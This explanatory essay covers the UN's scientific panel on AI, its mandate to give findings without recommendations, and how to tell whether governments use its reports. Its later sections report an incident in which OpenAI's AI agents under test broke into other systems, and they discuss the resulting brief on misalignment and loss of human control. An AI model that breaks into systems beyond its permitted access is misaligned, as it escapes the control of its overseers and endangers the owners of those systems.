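# What an international AI expert panel can do when governments and companies ignore its findings

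## What AI expert panels are and why most do not make recommendations

An international AI expert panel is a group of scientists and other specialists whom governments, or an organisation of governments, appoint to review the research on artificial intelligence (AI) and report on it. The UN General Assembly created one with 40 members in August 2025. On 1 July 2026 its co-chairs, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, held a press briefing by video link to present its first assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. (The short name for this body from here on is the UN panel.)

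Chris Reyes of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation asked the co-chairs whether technology companies and governments seemed willing to listen to such a panel, and what the co-chairs would do if they did not "heed your advice". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software, Ressa replied that the panel gives evidence and options but does not prescribe anything. She said the report documents the concentration of power over AI and lays out the available levers. Speaking for herself ("This is me speaking not as a panel chair"), she added that if governments then do not act, the facts have to go to the people, and what happens next is up to citizens in each country. She told the reporters that this was why the co-chairs were coming to them.

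Bengio added that other people do make recommendations, and mentioned scholars, people in government, and a speech that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had given at Davos. Neither co-chair said whether companies would listen or named a step that the panel itself would take. This is partly because Reyes asked about advice, which the General Assembly has not given the panel a mandate to provide.

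### Findings and recommendations

A finding is a statement about the evidence, and a recommendation is a statement that a named actor should take a specific action. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed certain levels of risk, but that the developers define those levels themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. The panel would have been making a recommendation if it had written that governments should set up an international body to examine new models before their release. At the briefing, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera English asked why it had not recommended such a body.

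Anyone who disputes the finding has to bring evidence, such as a company whose thresholds an outside auditor does check. But someone can accept the finding and still reject the recommendation because they think the body would cost too much or national testing would work better. Governments that accept the finding can also respond differently. One might require outside audits, while another might decide that the companies' own restraint is enough for now.

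Some expert bodies are assessment panels, whose mandate is to report what the evidence shows without saying what anyone should do about it. Others are advisory bodies, which have a mandate to recommend actions, though nobody is obliged to take them.

In practice, findings can be hard to distinguish from recommendations. The UN panel wrote in its report that a balanced approach to AI governance "would draw on a wide instrument spectrum", from binding law to voluntary codes. It also described structured dialogue between developers, states and scientists as critical, and a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. In each case the panel favoured a course of action but did not say who should take it. The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, came just as close to making recommendations when they spoke. A reporter from Rappler, Ressa's own news outlet, asked them what would improve the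 evidence on AI. Bengio remarked that this was a request for a recommendation, then described what more investment in independent research could achieve. Ressa listed three things that would "move the needle", beginning with access for independent evaluators.

### Three bodies and their mandates

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established the UN panel. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. The panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year, and it may also issue thematic briefs, which are short reports on one subject, whenever it thinks they are necessary. The Assembly appointed the members, who come from 37 countries including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, in February 2026. According to Ressa, they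 wrote the Preliminary Report in about a month and a half. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it. The panel's next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

The panel does not need governments to approve what it writes. Diplomats disagreed about this when they negotiated the resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). Its author, Tony Oweke, had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. That bloc wanted governments to have a loose channel for giving the panel administrative and governance guidance, and more say in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed more readily on keeping large technology companies at a distance, although Oweke counts four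 panel members whose main job is at a large US technology firm.

Governments help to set the questions for the older scientific panels, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart on biodiversity. They also review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. The UN panel avoids that delay, but no government has endorsed its findings, so none has to explain itself if it later disregards them.

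The International AI Safety Report is separate from the UN panel, though Bengio chairs it too, and two of its senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. It grew out of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government commissions it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides operational support, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also review the drafts, but the writers keep full discretion over the content.

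The first edition appeared in January 2025. Two shorter Key Updates followed on 15 October and 25 November because the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025) team. In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel, which has a broader remit. They left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the first edition had covered. They state that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". The introduction to the November update, which the Australian Department of Industry republished as *Second key update* (2025), contains the same sentence.

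Both of these are assessment panels in the sense given above. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was instead an advisory body, and made seven recommendations in its report *Governing AI for Humanity*. The UN's current standing panel is not allowed to make recommendations, though it cites that report for the premise that the United Nations is the foremost forum for risks of this scale.

### What "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" means

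The restriction on the UN panel comes from the first paragraph of the resolution, where the UN General Assembly asks for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report". The resolution does not define the phrase. On the ordinary reading, "policy-relevant" means that the panel should study questions governments have to decide, and "non-prescriptive" means that it should not tell them how to decide. The panel understands its task in much the same way. It describes its mandate as scientific, not political, and says its task is to document evidence, consensus and disagreement, and to identify the most urgent gaps in knowledge.

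The phrase still allows the panel to offer options, a word Ressa used in her answer to Reyes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did this in September 2026 in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. The panel presents the brief as a review of approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that decision-makers might consider, and states that it is not issuing recommendations. So the panel can write that another industry requires operators to report accidents and that the same method could work for AI, but not that governments should require AI companies to report accidents.

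Bengio has argued for more work of this kind. At a discussion with digital ministers, he and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, said that a layer of "policy options" was missing between scientific evidence and legislation, according to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. They proposed that scientists outline possible courses of action without dictating the choice. Such an option contains nearly everything in a recommendation, but no author endorses it and no government or company has to respond to it.

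### The case for the rule

When Elizondo pressed the co-chairs on the missing recommendation, Bengio said that policy recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and would pollute its ability to provide the evidence. Later in the briefing, he said that truth is different from preferences and gets distorted when people mix the two. The threshold example shows how this could happen. To recommend an international testing body, the panel would have to decide how much delay and expense a country should bear for a given reduction in risk. Scientists have no special authority on that question. A government that objected to the expense would then have a motive to attack the finding behind the recommendation.

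Bengio pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. His example is a reason to avoid government approval of a panel's summaries, which is a narrower point than his argument. Governments wrangle over the IPCC's summaries because they approve them, as Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations shows. The UN panel has no such step, so its independence from governments already protects it from that fight, whether or not it makes recommendations.

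Ressa argued that a report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters and China has 15%, so a report that either government could dismiss as a rival's programme would not reach the places where most advanced AI development happens. But her claim was a hope about the design, as the report had come out that day and she could not yet point to anyone who had used it. The International AI Safety Report also makes no recommendations, and its published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States, so leaving recommendations out does not by itself bring in every government.

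The rule probably also helps the experts agree. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation before all 40 members could accept them. Members from rival states can agree from the same test results that the best score on a hard examination rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. They would be much less likely to agree on who should license the systems tested.

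Finally, the co-chairs argued that prescribing is another body's job. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance that first met in Geneva a few days after the briefing. Bengio said the Dialogue has the political mandate to find convergence among member states, and Ressa told the reporters that the prescribing would happen there. But the General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Delegates can do that without asking anyone to act.

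Readers often see recommendations where the experts made none. The UN's news service covered the September brief in a story that Global Issues ran as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research institute, titled its summary of the 2026 safety report *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. If journalists and policy analysts turn findings into calls for action anyway, the rule against recommendations protects a panel from politics less than Bengio's argument assumes, though the panel can still truthfully reply that it made none.

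### The case against it

Several reporters at the briefing doubted that describing the science would be enough. Valeria Robecco of the Italian news agency ANSA asked what concrete commitment the co-chairs would push for in Geneva to keep their warning from becoming "another unenforced framework". A correspondent for Agence France-Presse (AFP) compared the panel with the IPCC. She said that climate scientists also concentrated on describing the science thirty years ago, that "it didn't work", and that many of them have since started telling governments what to do.

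The worry is that a report without recommendations is easy to welcome and then ignore. Ministers can agree with its findings and change nothing, and no critic can show that the government rejected anything. If the report made a recommendation, they would have to accept it, refuse it or stay conspicuously silent. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same briefing that "We can no longer say we did not know." The findings remove that excuse for inaction, but they do not tell ministers which action is overdue.

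No climate panel with a mandate to make recommendations worked alongside the IPCC, so the climate comparison cannot show whether governments would have cut emissions faster if the scientists had asked them to. Bengio nonetheless granted part of the point, telling the AFP correspondent that scientists have to get involved in policy and that he and Ressa do so outside the panel. Ressa also acknowledged that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder messages in the present information system.

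Other critics object to the wording that neutrality produces. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces how official definitions of AI changed over seven years. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as one that people design to operate with some autonomy and that works towards "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped both references to people in 2023, and the European Union restored the reference to design in its AI Act of 2024. In the UN panel's definition, AI systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of human objectives or developers. Salvaggio regards this as a political position that the panel took in an apparent attempt to avoid politics. He expects the omission to pass into the policies that governments base on the UN's assessment, which they treat as a reference point.

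In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar criticism of the September brief, which examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other systems. They argue that the panel's description of the agents' conduct shifts blame from the company to the model, and that the panel focused mostly on technical controls when existing liability law already offered grounds for action. They also argue that by choosing this incident as its first case and treating it as a problem of agents, the panel had already favoured technical answers over the ordinary question of who built the system and with what incentives. A panel can influence policy through the subjects it selects, even if it never makes recommendations.

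These criticisms fit some passages better than others. Salvaggio quotes with approval the panel's statement that the main drivers of harm are decisions about design and deployment. In the same report, the panel wrote that companies largely design their own safety evaluations, so assurance of safety depends mostly on "developer goodwill". The brief also includes a note attributing the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", although Tucker and colleagues think the panel forgot it in later pages.

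The General Assembly's rule does not require vague wording. "The company switched off the safeguard" is as much a finding as "the safeguard failed". The panel could name the responsible company throughout a brief and still recommend nothing. It can therefore answer the objection that its reports hide who is responsible by drafting them differently, but it would need a new mandate to answer the objection that its reports make no requests.

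### Who turns a finding into a request

Reyes's question has to change slightly for a body like the UN panel, which makes no recommendations for anyone to refuse. Governments and companies can only leave its findings unused, and they can do so without announcing it or even deciding to. Before anyone can hold them to account, somebody outside the panel has to turn a finding into a request.

The panel leaves others to decide which government, company or organisation should act and what it should do. For example, the panel found that developers define their own thresholds and that nobody outside verifies them. A member of parliament could ask the responsible minister whether the government will require outside verification, and by what date. A large shareholder could ask a developer's board to name an independent auditor. Either request is specific enough for the recipient to accept or decline,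 and for others to check what happened next.

Delegates to the Global Dialogue can make such requests if their governments wish. Legislators, regulators, campaigners and journalists can too, as can panel members speaking for themselves, as Ressa did on 1 July. How much work this takes depends on how the experts worded the finding. The sentence on thresholds is easy to turn into a request because it identifies the developers and what they have not done. This is harder with a sentence about systems that perceive, learn and act, because it doesn't identify anyone a legislator could summon.

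## How to tell whether a report has been ignored

Press coverage and ministers' speeches are poor evidence that anyone has used an expert report. A better test compares what governments and companies did after it came out with what they would have done if they had taken it seriously. It has four steps:

1. List the addressees, meaning the governments, companies or organisations that could act on the report.
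2. Write down what each would do, and by what date, if it took the report seriously.
3. Look for uptake, which is any traceable use of the report in a decision, rule, treaty, judgment or company policy.
4. Ask whether the addressee would have taken the same step without the report.

The UN panel found, for example, that nobody outside the leading AI developers verifies the developers' risk thresholds. This finding is addressed to the developers and the governments of the countries where they work, mainly the United States and China. A developer that took it seriously would let an outside auditor check its thresholds and publish the result. A government that did so would require such an audit or explain why existing checks were enough. An observer should write these expectations down before looking for results, because afterwards they could easily treat almost any announcement as a response.

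Signs that a report has been used can appear in the preamble of a law, a ministry's impact assessment, a budget or the revision history of a company's safety policy. A citation shows that somebody knew of the report, though it may have changed nothing. Officials also pick up ideas without citing them, so an observer who finds no citation should still ask the people who drafted the decision what they read.

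The fourth step is the hardest, and it is best to start by checking dates. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for AI developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order lets outsiders see the models, but it cannot be a response to the UN panel's report, which the panel presented on 1 July. It would also fall short of an audit because, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), it does not mention testing.

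When a decision comes after a report, the dates are much weaker evidence of whether the report influenced it. An observer can check whether the measure was already in earlier drafts and whether comparable governments adopted it without the report. The conclusion will usually be a judgement of likelihood. It should also be dated, because responses can take a long time. Five months after the Preliminary Report, few legislatures have had time to pass a law in response, and some earlier reports were acted on only after decades.

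### What counts as use

The sociologist Carol Weiss listed seven meanings of "using" research in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Later researchers usually reduce them to three. In instrumental use, a decision-maker does something specific because of the research. In conceptual use, the research changes how people understand a problem, without leading directly to any one decision. In symbolic use, someone cites research to justify a position they already held.

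In a study published in 1980, Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas asked 155 decision-makers in American mental health agencies to rate real research reports. The officials valued studies that challenged existing policy as well as those with instructions they could apply at once. But they were rating how useful a report would be, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they later did with it.

The four-step test works best for instrumental use, which tends to leave documents behind, and can easily miss conceptual use. Participants at a July 2026 discussion that the Brookings Institution helped to convene said the UN panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that went beyond capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) to include safety and security. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments had been the only group to rank capacity-building first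 in the written consultations before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, while most other groups ranked safety first. If governments ranked safety higher before the next session in May 2027, that would be some evidence of conceptual use, although a serious AI accident before then could cause the same change.

Symbolic use creates the opposite problem, because it leaves citations without any change in policy. For example, China's representative urged the panel in February 2026 to treat capacity-building as a core issue. If Beijing later cited the panel's findings on unequal access to AI in support of training programmes it was already running, an observer would find the citation even though the findings had not changed policy.

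### Five kinds of non-response

If the test finds no uptake, the next task is to establish what the addressee did instead.

Silence is the hardest response to interpret. In May 2026 the G7 countries updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, their own scheme for AI developers. The texts their leaders issued in June did not mention it. The leaders may have lost interest or thought the matter settled.

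Praise without action is easier to mistake for acceptance than other ways of ignoring a report, because the praise can be quoted as evidence that the report had an effect. For example, a minister might call the finding on thresholds timely, but neither require audits nor explain why they are unnecessary.

Acceptance without implementation means agreeing to a recommendation and then not carrying it out. This also happens with treaties. According to Richardson's published notes, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), African representatives in Geneva noted that many of their countries sign treaties but do not implement them at home.

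A government or company can also dispute the evidence. This helps the panel, which can check the objection and correct its report if necessary.

Rejecting the body itself is different because it does not depend on what the experts found. A government or company that does this denies that the body should exist, or that it should work on the subject.

### How the United States rejected the UN panel

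The United States did not reject the panel at first, and the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. At the same meeting, the American delegation called for a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States was therefore willing to stand alone that day, but it let the AI resolution pass.

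Six months later, in February 2026, the United States changed course and asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and an Associated Press story in The Republic give the same figures. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the panel had the support of nearly every country that voted and about 61% of the whole membership.

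The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel had published nothing yet, so she cannot have been objecting to its findings. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian state institutions.

Other American officials made similar statements during the year. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also described the Global Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In the same speech he called the risks that safety policy addresses "speculative", which comes closer to disputing the evidence.

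In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was highly sceptical of supranational governing bodies. But he added that officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

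The United States also attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office. She spoke about adoption and economic growth and, according to Richardson, argued that governments should involve industry in shaping standards because companies often understand AI development better than governments do.

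The United States therefore rejects the panel's authority but shows some willingness to listen and to discuss particular harms. This is a reason for anyone applying the four-step test to list the White House, Congress, the states and the American AI companies as separate addressees. A federal agency that will not cite a UN body might still act against deepfakes because of American research. The panel could welcome that result but could not claim it as uptake.

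### Why addressees accept some assessments and reject others

David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and other researchers asked why some global environmental assessments influence decisions and others do not. They concluded in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) and the book *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) that influence depends on whether the intended users see an assessment as relevant to a choice they face (salient), credible as science, and produced by a fair process that took account of their interests and values (legitimate).

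The researchers based this on case studies, including seasonal climate forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe and projections of sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii. The cases are good evidence of how an assessment can fail. For example, a scientifically sound forecast may not help a farmer decide what to plant. But the cases cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs, because the researchers chose them rather than sampling at random. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since people may judge a report more credible once they have found it convenient.

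The scheme still helps to sort the objections to the UN panel. The American complaint about the UN's mandate concerns legitimacy, so better evidence alone is unlikely to resolve it. Ukraine's complaint about one member concerns a conflict of interest, and the panel could respond by publishing how it handles such conflicts. In February, Britain's representative asked the panel to publish its working procedures, arguing that how widely governments used its reports would depend on trust in its independence and rigour.

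Serving one audience can make the panel less relevant to another. If it followed China's advice and focused mainly on capacity-building, for example, it would probably become more relevant to many developing countries but less so to governments worried about the most advanced models.

### Scoring the seven recommendations of 2024

It is easier to tell whether an advisory body's report has been ignored than an assessment panel's, because an advisory body writes down what it wants done. *Governing AI for Humanity*, published by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI in September 2024, contains seven recommendations. A few days later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that includes several of the same ideas.

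The scientific panel has published an annual report and a thematic brief. The Advisory Body also wanted quarterly digests on how AI could serve development, but the panel's mandate does not require them.

The policy dialogue also exists, in a weaker form. The Advisory Body asked for two meetings a year, but the Global Dialogue has met once, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

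The capacity network was meant to link training centres that would share expertise, computing power and data. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its founding framework in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The Berlin research institute HIIG (2026), the network's first German member, says the participating organisations come from more than 20 countries. When the network launched, its training programmes and shared computing were still at the planning stage.

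Three other items are partly in place. The Advisory Body wanted a small AI office reporting to the Secretary-General. The UN has had an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET) since 1 January 2025, but it covers digital technology in general. For the standards exchange, the nearest equivalents listed in UN ODET's *The Global Digital Compact Year 1* are international AI standards summits in 2024 and 2025. The summits bring standards bodies together, but the Advisory Body also asked for a permanent register of definitions and standards. The same document lists three meetings of a UN working group on data governance. These are a start on the data framework, but the Advisory Body wanted common rules specifically for AI training data.

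The global fund was to pay for computing, data and testing tools in countries that cannot afford them. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose ways of financing such work, but did not agree to create the fund. He replied in July 2025 with a report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which put the initial cost at $1 billion to $3 billion. UN officials have marked the commitment "Completed" on its page, the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, because he delivered the report. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling for governments to establish the fund, with a target of $3 billion, according to the United Nations in India, and there has been no sign since that it has opened.

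The table scores each item under two rules. The strict rule gives one point if the recommended body or framework exists and was set up for the recommended purpose, and zero otherwise. The other rule adds half a point where a UN body is doing part of the job or governments are working on it together.

| Recommendation | Position by December 2026 | Strict rule | Half-credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
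| Scientific panel | Exists and has reported | 1 | 1 |
| Policy dialogue | Has met once, with one more session to come | 1 | 1 |
| Standards exchange | Two summits on standards | 0 | 0.5 |
| Capacity network | Opened in July 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| Global fund | A costed proposal | 0 | 0 |
| Data framework | A working group on data governance | 0 | 0.5 |
| AI office | An office for all digital technology | 0 | 0.5 |
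| **Total** | | **3 of 7 (43%)** | **4.5 of 7 (64%)** |

From the same facts, a supporter of the UN could therefore say that it has carried out most of the report, and a critic could say that it has carried out less than half. Some of the scores are also debatable. If the network has to supply computing power to earn a full point, its score drops to half a point and the totals fall to 29% and 57%. If the digital office counts as the AI office and the network keeps its full point, the totals rise to 57% and 71%.

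Weighting by cost changes the result much more. The weighted rate is the sum of each item's cost multiplied by its score, divided by the total cost of all seven items. The Advisory Body did not price its recommendations, so this calculation assumes that each of the six items other than the fund costs $10 million. That is a generous assumption. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports that donors had committed $8.6 million by March 2026 to the UN's whole Digital Cooperation Fund, which covers much more than AI.

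If the global fund costs $1 billion, its lowest price, the seven items together cost $1.06 billion. The three fully implemented items cost $30 million, or 3% of that. Giving half credit for partly implemented items raises the rate to 4%. If the six items other than the fund cost $50 million each, the rates are still only 12% and 17%. The half-credit rate would reach 50% only if each of the six cost about $333 million.

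Cost measures effort rather than importance, and a cheap panel may matter more than an expensive fund. But weighting by cost helps account for the capacity network's dependence on the fund, which a simple count misses. The Advisory Body expected the fund to channel resources to the network. Without that money, the network can offer training more easily than computing power, so its full point in the table is probably too high.

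### Whether the cheap items came first

The order of events broadly fits the suspicion that governments adopt the cheap recommendations first. The digital office opened in January 2025, the General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue that August, and the network followed in July 2026. All four mainly need staff, meetings and experts' time, and the only item that needs billions has not been created.

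Even the cheap items are short of money. The Digital Cooperation Fund is asking donors to support the panel and to pay for delegates from developing countries to attend the Dialogue. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that the office serving both bodies would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, some from technology companies. It also listed American cuts to UN funding as one obstacle to the global fund. Guterres, the fund's most prominent advocate, is about to leave office after ten years, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026).

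Price does not explain everything. A register of standards and a set of rules for training data would also be cheap to write, but neither is complete. Both require governments, companies and standards bodies to agree on definitions, which is harder than agreeing to hold a meeting. Because the list has only one expensive item, nobody can separate the effect of its price from the effect of the American cuts.

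It is also uncertain how much credit the Advisory Body deserves for what does exist. The draft Global Digital Compact already included the scientific panel when the Advisory Body's final report appeared, according to *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, an Agence France-Presse story published in The Star. The final report therefore cannot have put the panel in the draft, but the Advisory Body may have done so earlier, since it had published an interim report and briefed member states during the negotiations.

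The link is easier to follow for the network. *WAIC 2026 Insights丨Mehdi SNENE* (2026), an interview with a UN official by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, traces the network to the Advisory Body's recommendation, although the centre helped to coordinate the network and has an interest in giving it a distinguished origin. The link is clearest for the fund, because governments cited the Advisory Body's proposal by name when they asked the Secretary-General for financing options. The fund is also the only one of the seven recommendations that scores zero under every rule.

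## What the UN panel can do under its own mandate

Nobody can score the UN panel's findings in this way, because the panel does not ask anyone to do anything. If governments and companies ignore the findings, the panel's next steps depend on its mandate, which the UN General Assembly set out in the twelve paragraphs of resolution 79/325. Those paragraphs give the panel several chances to repeat a finding, update it and present it to governments, but they do not require any government to respond.

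### What each provision allows

The panel can return to the same finding every year in its annual report. The Assembly asked it to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which can include research on what anyone has done about a known risk. In its next report, for example, the panel could state how many developers have let an outsider check their risk thresholds since July 2026, and which countries now require such checks. This would still be a finding, much like those in the follow-up reports of the independent panel on the COVID-19 pandemic.

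The panel can publish thematic briefs between annual reports and choose their subjects and dates. The main limit is that the Assembly confined both the panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI, so the panel could not, for instance, devote a brief to AI in weapons, even if the same models also had civilian users.

The panel may also form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It could ask a few members to follow what happens to each finding and to consult the researchers and campaigners who already track AI laws and company policies.

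The co-chairs may update the whole General Assembly and hear its members' views in an "interactive dialogue" up to twice a year. They could use such a meeting to name a finding and ask delegations what their governments have done about it. Delegations could decline to answer, but only in front of the others. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, opened one of these meetings in the first half of 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The panel had not yet published a report, so there were no findings to ask about.

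The panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue. The Assembly wrote this into the Dialogue's programme, so a government that dislikes the report cannot keep it off the agenda. But the panel does not control what follows. The Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors to co-chair each Dialogue, and they pick the main topics and write the summary.

Paragraph 8 is probably the most useful provision. It applies only to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, who must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out that the Dialogue itself is a non-negotiating format. The consultations are the only stage at which governments have to agree on something, although the agreement will not bind them.

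The co-chairs have to take account of the summaries of earlier Dialogues and of contributions from "other stakeholders", but paragraph 8 does not mention the panel's reports. A finding will therefore enter the consultations more easily if the Dialogue's co-chairs have put it in their summary. Otherwise, a government or another participant has to raise it.

The Assembly also encouraged UN agencies to consider the panel's work, within their existing mandates and resources, when they help countries build AI capacity. An agency that trains national regulators could respond to the finding on thresholds by adding a course on auditing AI developers. It would not have to wait for governments to agree, but regulators in countries without leading developers would have few chances to use the training.

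### No duty to reply and no record of action

The resolution does not require governments, companies or UN agencies to reply to the panel. The Assembly also did not ask anyone to record what happens to the panel's findings. It encouraged UN agencies to report on progress, but only in capacity-building.

The closest thing to an official record will be the Secretary-General's progress report on the Global Digital Compact. UN officials were due to start collecting data for it by the end of June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*. They will measure progress against the Compact's objectives, and creating the panel was one of its commitments. The panel could therefore appear in the report as a success even if nobody had used its findings.

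A government can set aside the panel's findings by doing nothing, and the resolution contains no procedure for anyone to point this out. When the Preliminary Report came out, however, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the realities it described were now "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside", according to UN ODET. The panel could partly make up for the missing procedure by including a record of action on its findings in each annual report. Or a university or campaign group could keep the record and the panel could cite it as existing research, which would take less of the members' time.

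### What came of the first cycle

The panel presented its Preliminary Report five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. At the launch, Guterres told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). CADE expects the panel's first full annual report in time for the second Dialogue, in May 2027.

More than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, attended the Geneva meeting. It began with a presentation of the panel's report, followed by discussions of AI's opportunities, unequal access and capacity, safety, and human rights. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, write that both the panel and the participants acknowledged a growing gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage its risks. But they conclude that the UN lacks the authority to turn such discussions into enforceable commitments. They also criticize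 the panel and the participants for paying too little attention to who was responsible for the harms they described.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) made the outcome sound firmer than it was. Speakers called for such a system, but delegations had not come to negotiate a text, and the meeting as a whole made no decision.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their summary by September. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

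- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

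The second area is closest to the panel's report, which documented how unequally computing power is distributed among countries. But the co-chairs would probably have included it without the panel, because governments had already ranked capacity-building first in the written consultations before Geneva. None of the four areas mentions the panel, outside checks on AI developers, or safeguards that lag behind capabilities. Only the condition about weighing risks resembles the panel's warnings, and it is too general to attribute to the panel.

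López and Tammsaar had reason to be cautious. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they had to plan the meeting carefully to keep all member states on board. They noted in the summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Most governments can accept a sentence about unequal computing power, but the finding on thresholds is more awkward because it implies criticism of particular companies and the countries that host them.

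After the 2027 meeting, the panel could send the co-chairs a one-page list of the findings that delegates discussed, to make those findings easier to use in their summary. It could do this without recommending anything. Civil-society groups already try to influence the summary. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, for example, sets out which points from Geneva they thought deserved recognition in it.

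### The September brief as a test

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day before world leaders began speaking in the General Assembly's annual debate. The brief examined how AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into other systems between May and July. If the panel had relied on its annual report, governments would have waited until May 2027 for this assessment.

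The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI timed the release deliberately. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel noted that leaders were gathering in New York and offered members for interviews during the week. It found that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term diplomats associate with the Security Council.

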